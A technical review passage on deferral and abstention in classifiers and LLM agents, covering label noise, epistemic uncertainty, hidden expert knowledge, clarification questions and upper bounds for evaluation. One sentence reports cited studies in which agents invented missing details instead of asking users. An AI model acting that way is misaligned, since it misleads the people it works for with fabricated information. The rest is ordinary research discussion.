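An operator with a fixed number of review slots doesn't need the correction, because multiplying every advantage by the same number doesn't change their order. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents the corresponding result for classifiers, which is that random label flips at a constant rate below one half preserve the expected ranking of classifiers by error rate.

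That guarantee concerns expected error rates, but training usually minimises some other loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that linear classifiers trained with many standard losses can end up no better than random guessing at any flip rate above zero. Diff-01 uses squared loss, which does not have this problem, so label flips shrink its ideal predictions without changing their order, as long as g can represent the smaller values.

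A confidence threshold also needs adjusting if the classifier learned from flipped labels. At ρ = 0.1, a model that fits the records perfectly outputs 0.884 in group A instead of 0.98, and 0.58 in B and C. A threshold of 0.90, which used to keep the easy cases, would now send all 1,000 for review.

Flipped labels also make small advantages harder to detect. Diochnos gives Angluin and Laird's bound on the number of cases needed to select a good classifier from a finite set. The bound grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)² because flips shrink the difference between two deciders but leave its random variation almost unchanged. The last column below gives the number of labels at which the measured advantage equals 1.96 standard errors, assuming two deciders who disagree on 10% of cases and a true advantage of 0.02.

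| Flip rate ρ | Measured advantage in C | Labels needed for an advantage of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 960 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 1,500 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 2,700 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 6,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 24,000 |

The advantage shrinks less when there are many classes and mistakes are spread evenly over them. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes noise that replaces a label, with probability p, by one drawn uniformly from all the classes. A replaced label is equally likely to match any decider's answer, so the advantage is multiplied by 1 − p. With 100 classes and 10% of labels wrong, p is about 0.101, and an advantage of 0.30 falls only to 0.27.

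Labeling mistakes are rarely spread so evenly in practice, and when they are more common in some kinds of case, the order in which cases are deferred can change as well. Suppose the second decider has an advantage of 0.30 on handwritten forms, where clerks swap 30% of labels, and 0.15 on typed forms, which clerks label without error. Measured against the recorded labels, the advantages are 0.12 and 0.15, so a rule trained on those labels sends typed forms for review first, even though reviewing a handwritten form corrects twice as many mistakes on average.

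## Deferring on ignorance instead of total uncertainty

A learned deferral rule needs the second decider's past answers, which an operator may not have when a new reviewer has just started. The operator can instead rank cases by the model's estimated epistemic uncertainty alone. In the three-group example, ranking by a perfect estimate would send group C for review and leave group B with the model. This works if the estimate measures the model's ignorance and the second decider has knowledge the model lacks.

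### Abstaining on regret

Franc and Paplham apply this idea to abstention. Under their rule, the *epistemic reject option*, the model abstains when its expected regret, E(x), exceeds a fixed penalty δ. This rule minimizes expected loss when the loss is only the model's regret if it answers and δ if it abstains.

When the aim is to avoid wrong labels, the expected regret is

E(x) = E[max_y p(y | x, θ)] − max_y p(y | x)

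Here θ is the model's unknown parameters, and p(y | x) is the label probability averaged over all plausible values of θ. The formula above is the zero-one measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is 0.35 in group C and zero in group B. With δ = 0.15, the model abstains on C and answers on B, whereas Chow's rule treats the two groups alike whatever the abstention cost.

As shown earlier, a threshold on regret is also the best deferral rule when the second decider always names the most likely label. If an imperfect second decider removes the same fraction of the regret on every case, the cases keep the same ranking. In group C, the second decider removes 0.30 of the 0.35 regret, or 86%. At that fraction, a review cost of 0.15 corresponds to a regret threshold of 0.175.

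Franc and Paplham tested the rule on simulated data, where the model predicted a number generated by a cubic curve plus noise. They averaged the regret on the inputs the model kept, over all coverage levels and 3,000 repetitions. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty gave the lowest regret at every training-set size. Ranking by total uncertainty did nearly as well with little data, when most of the uncertainty was ignorance, but fell behind as the data grew and most of the remaining uncertainty was noise. The model knew the size of the noise and the distribution the curves came from, so the experiment confirms the theory but doesn't test whether a neural network could estimate regret well enough.

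### When the two rankings agree

In the follow-up, Paplhám and colleagues applied fourteen uncertainty methods to images with repeated human labels. They used the annotators' vote shares as the true probabilities, which let them calculate each model's regret under log loss.

Most images rank nearly the same by regret as by total expected loss. The rank correlation between the two was 0.99 on CIFAR-10H and a median of 0.95 across five other image collections when the networks were trained on one label per image. On such data, a perfect ignorance score would select almost the same cases as a perfect total-uncertainty score. The median fell to 0.76 when the networks were trained on the full vote shares, because more of the remaining loss was noise.

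The two orders differed clearly on two of the collections, but current methods could make little use of the difference. The best possible combination of a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates was typically only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal orderings than the better of the two estimates alone.

An uncertainty method that excels at detecting unfamiliar inputs may be a poor choice for deferral. On CIFAR-10H, how well a method identified regret was almost unrelated to how well it detected images from other data sets. The rank correlation was 0.18 for similar data sets and 0.04 for very different ones.

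### Sending a judge's items to experts

Companies often use a language model as a *judge* to grade outputs in place of human experts. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) of Composo AI tests whether an ignorance score can select the items that experts should label.

The method estimates how a pool of experts would divide over each item. It represents this belief with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two labels. If q is the judge's predicted distribution and c counts the expert labels already in hand, the updated belief is

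Dirichlet(λq + c)

λ expresses trust in the judge as a number of labels. A small regression estimates λ from features of the item, such as its similarity to labeled items.

Suppose the judge predicts that 60% of experts will choose label 1, and λ is 5. An item without expert labels starts with counts of 3 and 2. Another item has ten labels that split 6–4, which brings its counts to 9 and 6. The best estimate is 60% for both, so both have a total uncertainty of 0.971 bits. But the epistemic part is 0.13 bits for the first item and 0.05 for the second. On average, one more label would remove about seven times as much squared error from the first item's estimate as from the second's.

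Lail first tested the method on 500 three-sided dice, using the model gpt-5.6-terra as the judge. The judge read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to very informative. Up to ten actual rolls served as expert labels. The aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the die's true randomness and −0.12 with the error in the estimated probabilities. The epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.66 with that error and 0.08 with the true randomness.

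Each component therefore tracked its own target, though the regression had an advantage because Lail gave it data on how informative each description was. The judge's stated confidence was useless by comparison, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when it nearly revealed the answer.

The second test used 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, a language-inference data set with 100 annotations per item. Lail revealed between zero and ten labels for each item, then selected a tenth of the items for further labels. For each item, the error was the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated label shares and those of held-out annotators, which ranges from 0 to 2. The table gives the total error removed.

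| Items ranked by | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Estimated ignorance (mutual information) | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels first | 14.3 |
| Expected value of one more label | 12.7 |
| Spread of the belief | 12.1 |
| Random order | 8.3 |
| Entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Judge's stated confidence | 8.1 |
| Entropy after adding the labels in hand | 6.9 |

Ranking by ignorance, measured as mutual information, removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than chance. The difference was 6.8 (95% interval 1.7 to 11.9). But Lail had planned to base the main comparison on ranking by the expected value of one more label, and the interval for that rule's advantage over entropy includes zero. The result for mutual information is therefore exploratory.

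Choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well, because the regression estimated that the judge was about equally reliable on every item, with each prediction worth about five labels. Differences in ignorance therefore came mostly from the label counts. The test supports taking existing labels into account, but it doesn't show that the method can identify items unfamiliar to the judge.

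Lail's labels also differ from most deferral in that they help estimate how the experts divide, whereas an operator who defers a case usually wants one correct verdict. The earlier item had three votes for label 1 and two for label 0. If the next expert chooses label 0, the counts tie, and if the expert chooses label 1, its lead grows. One more label therefore improves the estimated shares but leaves the chance of predicting another expert's answer at 60% on average. The label would help a team that wants to know how contested an item is, but not one that only needs the likelier answer.

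Buying labels to retrain a model is a different problem, because a label's value then depends on how much it improves the model's predictions on other cases. Paplhám and colleagues found that choosing training images by their true regret worked about as well as random choice, or worse, on most of their image datasets.

### Ignorance about the class that matters

Mutual information gives one number per case, which does not identify the labels that the model is unsure about. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide it into approximate contributions from each class. If a Bayesian network gives class k an average probability μ_k, and that probability has variance σ_k² across draws of the weights, the contribution is

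C_k = σ_k² / (2μ_k)

Dividing each class's variance by its average probability gives rare classes more weight. Suppose half the draws give a dangerous disease a probability of 0.01 and half give it 0.15. The average probability is 0.08 for "disease" and 0.92 for "no disease", while the variance is the same for both. After the division, "disease" contributes 11.5 times as much to the epistemic uncertainty as "no disease" does.

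Toure and Stephens applied this to diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They combined 39,970 retinal photographs from three collections and treated the two most severe of four grades as critical. They measured safety by the share of critical cases the model classified as safe, counting only cases it did not defer. When the model kept 80% of all cases, this share was 30.2% with the class-specific score, 33.9% with mutual information and 40.1% with entropy. Averaged over all coverage levels, the shares were 28.5%, 43.6% and 60.4%.

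The advantage depended on how the researchers sampled the network's weights. With dropout, the class-specific score was barely better than mutual information, at 0.419 against 0.425. Another of their scores, which rises when probability shifts between safe and critical classes from one draw of the weights to the next, did best at 0.197. No doctor read the removed photographs, so the study measures abstention but not how many critical cases a doctor would have caught.

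Regret can achieve the same focus without a separate class score if it weights each mistake by how bad it is. In the disease example, "no disease" is the better answer at both plausible probabilities when all mistakes are equally bad, so the regret is zero. Suppose instead that a missed disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The model should still answer "no disease" at a probability of 0.08, with an expected loss of 0.80 false alarms. Someone who knew the right probability would raise the alarm at 0.15 but not at 0.01, for an average loss of 0.475. The regret is the difference, 0.325 false alarms, which may well justify a review.

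### Correcting ambiguous concepts

One experiment seems to favour the opposite rule, asking about the most ambiguous points first. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, studied models that first predict simple concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then derive the final label from them. They measured epistemic uncertainty about each concept by the disagreement among five small networks, and aleatoric uncertainty with a separate output trained, where possible, on disagreement among annotators.

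The researchers then replaced some of the predicted concepts with their recorded values. Replacing the concepts with the highest aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy by 18.9 percentage points on average, compared with 4.3 for those with the highest epistemic uncertainty. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that annotators tend to disagree about concepts that strongly influence the final label, whereas epistemic uncertainty often concerns rare patterns that matter less.

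Another explanation is that the recorded values contain information that the text does not. If a review is so vague that only 60% of annotators would say it praises the service, replacing the model's 0.60 with the recorded answer is like revealing how a coin landed. A second reader of the same review could not supply that information. An experiment that used a new reader's answers instead of the recorded ones would help decide between the explanations.

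The evidence is also thin. The averages come from two runs on film reviews and one on restaurant reviews. The paper lists choosing concepts at random as a comparison but gives no results for it. It describes replacing five concepts, but the restaurant data have only four, so both ways of choosing concepts would have replaced all of them.

The model's accuracy on whole restaurant reviews better supports deferring on ignorance. It was 85.7% on reviews with high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, and 56.6% on those with the reverse. Mukherjee and colleagues still recommend having people check the first kind, because readers may legitimately disagree with the model's answer. That may be worthwhile for reasons other than accuracy, but accuracy has less room to improve on those reviews.

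### When the rule sends the wrong cases

An ignorance score describes only the first model, so it can send cases to a second decider who is just as ignorant. Suppose 100 new cases look exactly like group C to the model, but the second decider has no experience of them and is also right only 60% of the time. Both sets get the same score, so of 200 review slots, about 133 go to group C and 67 to the new cases. The reviews then correct 40 mistakes, instead of the 60 they would correct if all 200 slots went to group C. After subtracting a review cost of 0.15 mistakes per case, the net gain falls from 30 to 10.

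The second decider may be worse than the model on unfamiliar inputs. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes a system that sends inputs unlike the training data to a person. It recommends adjusting how unusual an input must be before the system sends it, because the model may still outperform the person on some of these inputs, especially those close to the training data.

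Label noise can also raise the epistemic score. Toure and Stephens replaced between 10% and 50% of training labels at random and compared how much the two uncertainty estimates rose. In their best Bayesian networks trained from scratch, the epistemic estimate changed by less than 0.05% for each 1% rise in the aleatoric one. When they trained only a Bayesian final part on top of a fixed, pretrained network, it changed by between 0.74% and 1.97%. Some increase is legitimate, since a model learns less from noisy labels. But the contrast suggests that adding a Bayesian layer to an existing model, which is convenient and takes little compute, may produce a score that leads to noisy cases being sent for review.

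Even a useful ranking can be hard to turn into a threshold. In the glaucoma study by Wundram and Baumgartner, most uncertainty scores were close to zero, and a small change in the threshold sometimes made the system defer every image. For the Bayesian network, the relevant differences were in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Deferring a fixed share of cases reduces this problem, but cases with nearly equal scores remain hard to rank.

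The rule fails most seriously when the model is confidently wrong. If every member of an ensemble makes the same confident mistake, the estimated ignorance is zero, so the rule never defers the case, however much a second decider could help. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the model was wrong on 21.2% of reviews where both kinds of uncertainty were low. Some of these errors came from phrases such as "not bad", which the model treated as negative.

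### Choosing between ignorance and advantage

The best rule defers the cases that the second decider will handle better, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also points out. An estimate of that decider's advantage is therefore preferable to an ignorance score when there are enough reliably labelled cases with the decider's answers and new cases resemble them. It can detect ignorance that the classifier and the second decider share, as well as confident mistakes that follow a recognisable pattern. An ignorance score is the better choice when those answers are missing and there is good reason to think the second decider is better informed on most cases.

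The learned rule can also take the ignorance score as an input, which combines the two approaches. In the three-group example, the mutual information from a good ensemble would let the rule distinguish B from C and learn the right advantage for each, instead of predicting the average for both. The score's scale then doesn't matter, because the rule learns from past cases what advantage to expect at each value.

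*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) offers a compromise for when only a few answers from each expert are available. Its method uses conformal prediction to list the plausible labels for a case, then selects the expert who best distinguishes between them. It needed up to 91.3% fewer labels per expert than learned rules while maintaining accuracy when data were scarce. But the list doesn't show why the labels are plausible. In group B, both labels would be on the list, and even an expert who usually tells them apart could not improve on the model.

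If the kinds of case change over time, epistemic uncertainty can also indicate when to stop relying on a learned rule. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues use it to switch between deferral policies. The two methods they propose both outperformed existing ones in fraud detection.

An operator who starts with an ignorance score can collect the data for an advantage estimate by also sending a small random sample of all cases to the second decider. The sample will include confident answers that the score would never select, so it can also reveal mistakes in those answers.

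## When the second decider knows more than the model

The limit on deferral assumes that the second decider's answer carries no information about the label beyond the input x. This assumption fails for a clinician who has examined the patient or a loan officer who has met the applicant. Deferral can then reduce error by more than the model's avoidable error, even on cases where the model already predicts as well as its input allows.

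### A higher limit

Let z stand for whatever the second decider sees and the model does not. Given x and z, the second decider is right with probability at most max_y P(y | x, z), so the limit on the system's accuracy rises from

E[max_y P(y | x)] to E[max_y P(y | x, z)]

The second value is never lower, because someone who sees z can ignore it. It is higher only if z sometimes changes which label is more likely. If z split group B into halves with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55 for label 1, the split would not raise the value, because label 1 would still be more likely in both halves.

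Suppose instead that a clinician learns something during the examination that divides the 200 cases in B into 125 where label 1 has probability 0.90 and 75 where it has probability 0.10. Label 1 still makes up 60% of the group, so nothing changes for a model given only x, but the clinician is right 90% of the time. Deferring B now adds 60 correct answers per 1,000 cases, or 6 points, as much as deferring C. The limit for the whole set rises from 89.8% to 95.8%.

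The table shows accuracy after subtracting a cost of 0.15 mistakes per review.

| Cases deferred | Second decider sees only x | Second decider also sees z in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| B only | 79.8% | 85.8% |
| C only | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| B and C | 82.8% | 88.8% |

The extra fact changes which deferral rule works best. A confidence threshold defers both B and C. This plan gained nothing after costs without the extra fact, but it is now the best of the four. Ranking cases by epistemic uncertainty does worse, because even a perfect estimate of that uncertainty is zero in B, where the model has already learned η(x). A rule trained on the clinician's past answers would find an advantage of 0.30 in both groups, even if nobody knew what z was.

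The higher limit applies to someone who uses both x and z. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that one decider's information can be worth more combined with the other's than alone. Suppose a disease has a probability of 10%, and the scan and the bedside examination each independently multiply its odds by five. Either finding alone raises the probability to 36%, so "no disease" remains the better answer, but together they raise it to 74%. A clinician who receives the case without the scan would see only the 36% and answer "no disease".

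### Testing for hidden knowledge

An operator can check whether the second decider has information the model lacks without knowing what that information is. If the second decider's answers depend only on the input x and chance, they should not predict the outcome among cases with the same x.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a statistical test. The test pairs cases with identical inputs, swaps the expert's two answers within each pair with probability one half, and recounts the mistakes. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is roughly the share of rounds in which the swapped answers contain no more mistakes than the real ones.

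A swap changes the number of mistakes only if the two cases have different answers and different outcomes. In 100 pairs from the reworked group B, about 38 swaps would add mistakes and fewer than one would remove them. For a reviewer who picks label 1 at random 60% of the time, about 12 swaps would add mistakes and about 12 would remove them.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The inputs were the nine items in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. The expert's answer was the physician's decision on whether to admit the patient. The outcome was whether the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

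Among 1,000 pairs with identical inputs, 42 swaps would have added mistakes and 2 would have removed them (p < 0.001). The physicians therefore used information that the nine items do not contain. They may have considered whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out, but the test cannot identify what they used. The other 956 pairs provided no evidence of extra information, because those swaps would not have changed the number of mistakes.

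Deferring to someone who knows things the model doesn't may not raise accuracy. The physicians' decisions were right for 55% of patients, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. If all mistakes count equally, deferring every patient to the physicians would therefore lower accuracy by 24 percentage points. However, the physicians admitted 86% of patients, including 99% of those who had a bad outcome, and the score rule would have caught only 73% of that group. The physicians may still be the better choice if missing a serious bleed is much worse than an unnecessary admission.

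### Using the answer as evidence

The operator can avoid that loss by treating the expert's answer as another input instead of the final decision. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, first sort cases into groups within which no model from a chosen class can predict the outcome. In each group, they then fit a line that predicts the outcome Y from the expert's answer Ŷ. They prove that, if the grouping is exact, the squared error is lower than that of every model in the class by at least

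4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)²

In the reworked group B, the covariance is 0.1875, which guarantees a reduction of at least 0.141. The actual reduction is 0.15, from 0.24 to 0.09.

One study compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. All eight algorithms gave a positive answer on 148 of the 500 images. In this group, the three radiologists correctly cleared 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of the healthy patients, but missed some of the sick ones. Their answers therefore contained information that the algorithms' answers lacked.

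Deferring these images to the radiologists would still have gained almost no accuracy. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition. The algorithms always answered yes, so they were right 106 times. The radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. They also saw only the X-ray, so any extra information came from reading the same image differently, which a better model could learn to do.

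*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) later reported a similar result for the emergency patients. It sorted them into seven groups within which small decision trees could predict little more about outcomes. The physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups, but adding those decisions lowered the squared error on 724 held-out patients only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant difference.

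Selective deferral looked more useful. One policy consulted physicians for only one group of patients and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who had no bad outcome, while physicians admitted 77.0%. But it caught only 97.4% of patients with a bad outcome, and clinical guidelines call for at least 99%.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much a second decider could add. They calculate the best expected score achievable using both the model's prediction and the person's answer, then subtract the best achievable using the prediction alone. When the score is accuracy, the difference is 0.30 in both C and the reworked B. This shows that the second decider is worth consulting, but not why.

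The swap test can distinguish B from C because it compares cases with the same input, not just the same prediction. It would detect the clinician's knowledge in B but find nothing in C, where the second decider only makes better use of x. A larger model could therefore replace the second decider in C, but in B the operator would have to record the missing fact and retrain the model with it.

People may also fail to use the model's information when they make the final decision. In a test on deepfake videos, Guo and colleagues found that the model's predictions contained about 65% of the available decision-relevant information, while people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. The decisions people made after seeing the model's predictions contained only about 30%.

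### Labels that share a source with the reviewer

Another weakness of the X-ray study is that the "correct" label was the majority vote of five other radiologists. Radiologists who share training and habits may agree for reasons unrelated to the patient's lungs. A second decider can then match the labels more often than the model without being right about the patient more often.

Suppose the recorded labels in group B are one clinic's verdicts, which follow a local habit unrelated to the disease. The disease is present in 60% of patients, whatever the verdict. A second decider from the same clinic shares the habit, assigns label 1 in 62.5% of cases and matches the records 90% of the time. Deferring B adds 60 right answers when scored against the records. But the second decider is right about the disease only 0.625 × 0.60 + 0.375 × 0.40 = 52.5% of the time, so deferral leads to 15 fewer correct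 answers about the disease.

The swap test cannot detect this problem. The habit helps predict the recorded label and is not captured in x, so the test gives the same result as it would for a clinician with real knowledge. As with other mistakes that annotators share, the operator needs an outside reference, here an outcome that neither the second decider nor their close colleagues produced.

The emergency-room study partly meets this condition. A specialist, not the admitting physician, usually decided whether a patient needed an urgent procedure, and the records included patients who went home and came back. But admission can change what happens to a patient, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that affect the outcome.

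Guo and colleagues provide cleaner evidence from another set of chest X-rays, where the labels came from two blood tests instead of radiologists' opinions. For each of the five image models, the radiologists' reports and the model's predictions added information to each other. Shared labelling habits cannot explain this result, although the reports may have helped partly because radiologists read the images better than the models did.

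Clinicians' judgement can also enter the model's inputs. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, note that an order for an unplanned test may reveal that a clinician already suspects a problem. They cite a study of an early sepsis prediction model (sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection). The model's ROC AUC was 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but it fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning were excluded. An updated version's AUC fell by only about 0.02 in a similar check.

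If the model's inputs already reflect some of what the clinician knows, a comparison on those records will understate how much the clinician could add at an earlier stage. Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating the model at the stage where the hospital will use it. For claims that a model recognises a change before clinicians do, they propose an independent reference, such as labels from reviewers who see only the information available at that time. This keeps hindsight out of the labels, but reviewers with the same training may still share habits.

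### Asking for the missing fact

If the model lacks a fact that someone else knows, asking for the fact may lead to a lower expected loss than handing over the case. Suppose asking a question counts as 0.05 mistakes and the model has learned from past records how to use the answer. With the earlier losses of 0.30 for abstaining and 0.15 for a review, the expected losses per case are as follows.

| Group | Answer | Abstain | Defer | Ask, then answer |
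|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| B, reworked | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The best plan is to answer in A, ask in B and defer in C. Asking is useless in C because the input already contains everything needed, but the model cannot interpret it.

The person may not know the answer. If the model defers B whenever that happens, asking first has a lower expected loss than deferring immediately only if the person can answer more than a third of the time.

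Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that research on chatbots needs to address this choice more than it needs another way to split uncertainty in two. They treat *underspecification*, which arises when users leave the task unclear or omit a necessary fact, as a separate source of uncertainty. For example, a user may ask for a film's release date without naming the country. More training cannot remove this uncertainty, because the missing fact concerns one user's request. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of test questions in a collection of Google queries were ambiguous.

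Kirchhof and colleagues also note that a system that asks too many questions loses the user's interest, while one that never asks must answer vaguely or silently guess. One objection is that a model could learn when to ask from records of past conversations. They accept this for standardised exchanges such as customer service, but warn that the model may routinely ask for information the user has already given.

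*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* distinguishes clarification, where an agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps) asks a question and then makes the decision itself, from deferral, where it hands the decision over. The survey describes a rule that selects the question with the largest expected information gain about the user's intent and asks it only if that gain exceeds the penalty for asking.

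Information gain can favour the wrong question when the aim is a correct label. Suppose one question about group B would identify 20% of cases as certain to have label 1 and leave the rest with a 0.50 probability of it. This gains 0.17 bits, but accuracy stays at 60% because label 1 is still at least as likely as the alternative in every case. Another question would split the group into halves with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.40 for label 1. This gains only 0.12 bits but raises accuracy to 70%. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) comes closer to what an operator needs, because it also requires the answer to improve the agent's next actions.

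According to the survey, agents should also ask users what they want, but shouldn't rely on them for facts they may not know. Agents should seek help before taking a step they cannot undo, because even a perfect reviewer may be unable to repair the damage afterwards.

An agent's confidence score may be low because the task is hard or because the request is vague, so the agent cannot decide whether to ask the user from that score alone. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompts the model to report two numbers at each step, its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. The agent asks the user when its uncertainty about the request reaches a threshold. On simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately vague, this raised the F1 score for asking at the right time by 73% over a single confidence score, averaged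 across five models. F1 here measures whether agents recognised vague requests, so it doesn't show how many more tasks they completed.

Training can also help an agent decide when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that, in one test, asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. By contrast, *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites studies in which language models asked too rarely, especially in long conversations, and agents invented missing details instead of asking for them.

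## Judging a deferral system against the right upper bound

Evaluators usually compare a deferral system with an ideal score, often one that is achievable only if labels involve no chance. When labels are noisy, a good system can then appear to have room for large gains that no rule could have achieved.

### Two curves and their reference lines

An *accuracy–coverage curve* describes abstention. The evaluator sorts the test cases by confidence, keeps the most confident share c and plots the accuracy on those cases against c. In the three-group example, accuracy stays at 98% up to 60% coverage, where the model has answered all of group A. It then falls to 88.5% at 80% coverage and 82.8% at full coverage.

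The usual reference line is the *perfect ordering*, which ranks every case the model gets right ahead of every case it gets wrong. If the model's overall accuracy is a, accuracy on this line stays at 100% up to a coverage of a and then falls as a/c, where c is the coverage. Researchers often summarise a model's shortfall as the area between this line and the model's own curve, called the excess area under the risk–coverage curve (excess AURC).

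A ranking based on x can follow this line only if the model's chance of being right, η_h(x), is 0 or 1 for every input. In group B that chance is 0.60, so the perfect ordering would have to pick out the 120 or so cases whose labels happened to be 1. The best ordering from x alone sorts cases by η_h(x), which puts group A first, then the larger part of C (0.95), then B (0.60), then the smaller part of C (0.05).

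| Order of the cases | Accuracy at 80% coverage |
|---|---|
| By the model's confidence | 88.5% |
| By the true chance of being right | 93.8% |
| Perfect ordering | 100% |

The model's curve is 11.5 points below the perfect ordering here, and no ranking could recover 6.2 of them.

An *accuracy–deferral curve* plots the whole system's accuracy against the share of cases it defers. It runs from the model's accuracy, 82.8%, to the second decider's, 88.8%. Deferring at random gives a straight line between these ends, which reaches 84.0% when 20% of cases are deferred. At the same rate, a confidence threshold that breaks ties at random reaches 85.8%, and a rule that defers group C reaches 88.8%. A horizontal line at 89.8%, one minus the Bayes error, marks the limit for any second decider who sees the same inputs as the model.

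### What a hindsight oracle counts

Many evaluations use a higher upper bound, the *hindsight oracle*, which counts a case as correct if any available decider turned out to be right, as though the system had known which answer to use. This bound is sensible when the input determines whether each decider is correct. When labels are noisy, it also credits answers that matched the label by chance.

Suppose the second decider predicts label 0 in a random half of group B, while the model always predicts label 1. Where they agree, they are right 60% of the time. Where they disagree, one of them must be right, so the oracle scores 100%. It averages 80% over the group, although no rule that sees only x can exceed 60%. The second decider is right only 50% of the time, so each deferral from B reduces the expected number of correct answers by 0.10.

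A worse second decider can even raise the oracle's score. A person who always chooses label 0 in B is right 40% of the time, yet the oracle then scores 100%. An evaluator who treats the gap to the oracle as room for improvement would conclude that this person could improve the system most.

With the reviewer who names label 0 half the time, the oracle scores 93.8% over all 1,000 cases, 11.0 points above the model, but only 7.0 points are avoidable error. A rule that defers exactly group C gains 6.0 points, so it recovers 86% of the avoidable error but appears to close only 55% of the gap to the oracle.

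### Splitting the gap to perfect ordering

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) try to explain why real models fall short of the perfect ordering. They bound the gap at each coverage level by a sum of five terms.

| Source of the gap | Definition |
|---|---|
| Noise | Average of 1 − η_max(x) over the accepted cases |
| Model limits | Average absolute difference between η_h(x) and η(x) over the accepted cases |
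| Ranking | Average η_h(x) over the best selection of the same size, minus its average over the accepted cases |
| Sampling | A margin that shrinks as 1/√n for n test cases |
| Training and shift | Imperfect optimisation, and test data that differ from the training data |

Their experiments varied these sources separately. On an artificial problem with two interlocking crescents of points, the gap grew when they spread the crescents into each other and shrank when they replaced a logistic regression with a small neural network. Larger networks also came closer to the perfect ordering on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. To test noise in real data, they used CIFAR images that several people had labelled. The curve was lower for images on which the labellers disagreed more. The gap also widened when the data shifted, as it did with artificially corrupted images and with tissue scans from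 a hospital absent from the training data.

Their most useful finding for an operator is that recalibration cannot change the curve if it preserves the order of the confidence scores, because it then selects the same cases at every coverage level. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one constant before the softmax, preserves the order when there are two labels. With more labels, it can change the order. In one three-label example, two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512, which become 0.411 and 0.428 at a temperature of 3. Such swaps are rare. In the experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap because averaging their predictions reordered the cases.

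Rabanser and Papernot found a similar pattern in language models. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the excess area was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's excess area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the "noisiest" quarter. The researchers attribute this difference to noise, but they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed. An exam question with one correct answer can produce disagreement because it is hard, so part of the 0.316 may be due to ignorance that a better model would not have.

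### An error in the bound and an exact identity

The term for model limits doesn't measure those limits. With two labels, η(x) is the probability of label 1, whereas η_h(x) is the probability of whichever label the model predicts. If η(x) is 0.10, a model that predicts label 0 is optimal, yet its term is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. A model that predicts label 1 is wrong 90% of the time, and its term is zero.

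The printed bound can therefore fail. If η(x) is 0.10 everywhere and the model always predicts label 1, the perfect ordering reaches 100% accuracy at 10% coverage while the model reaches 10%, a gap of 90 points. The terms in the bound add up to only about 10 points, because the noise term is 10 points, the terms for model limits and ranking are zero, and the sampling term is negligible with a large test set.

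Replacing η(x) with η_max(x) repairs the term and gives an exact identity. For any set S of accepted cases,

Error on S = E[1 − η_max(x) | S] + E[η_max(x) − η_h(x) | S]

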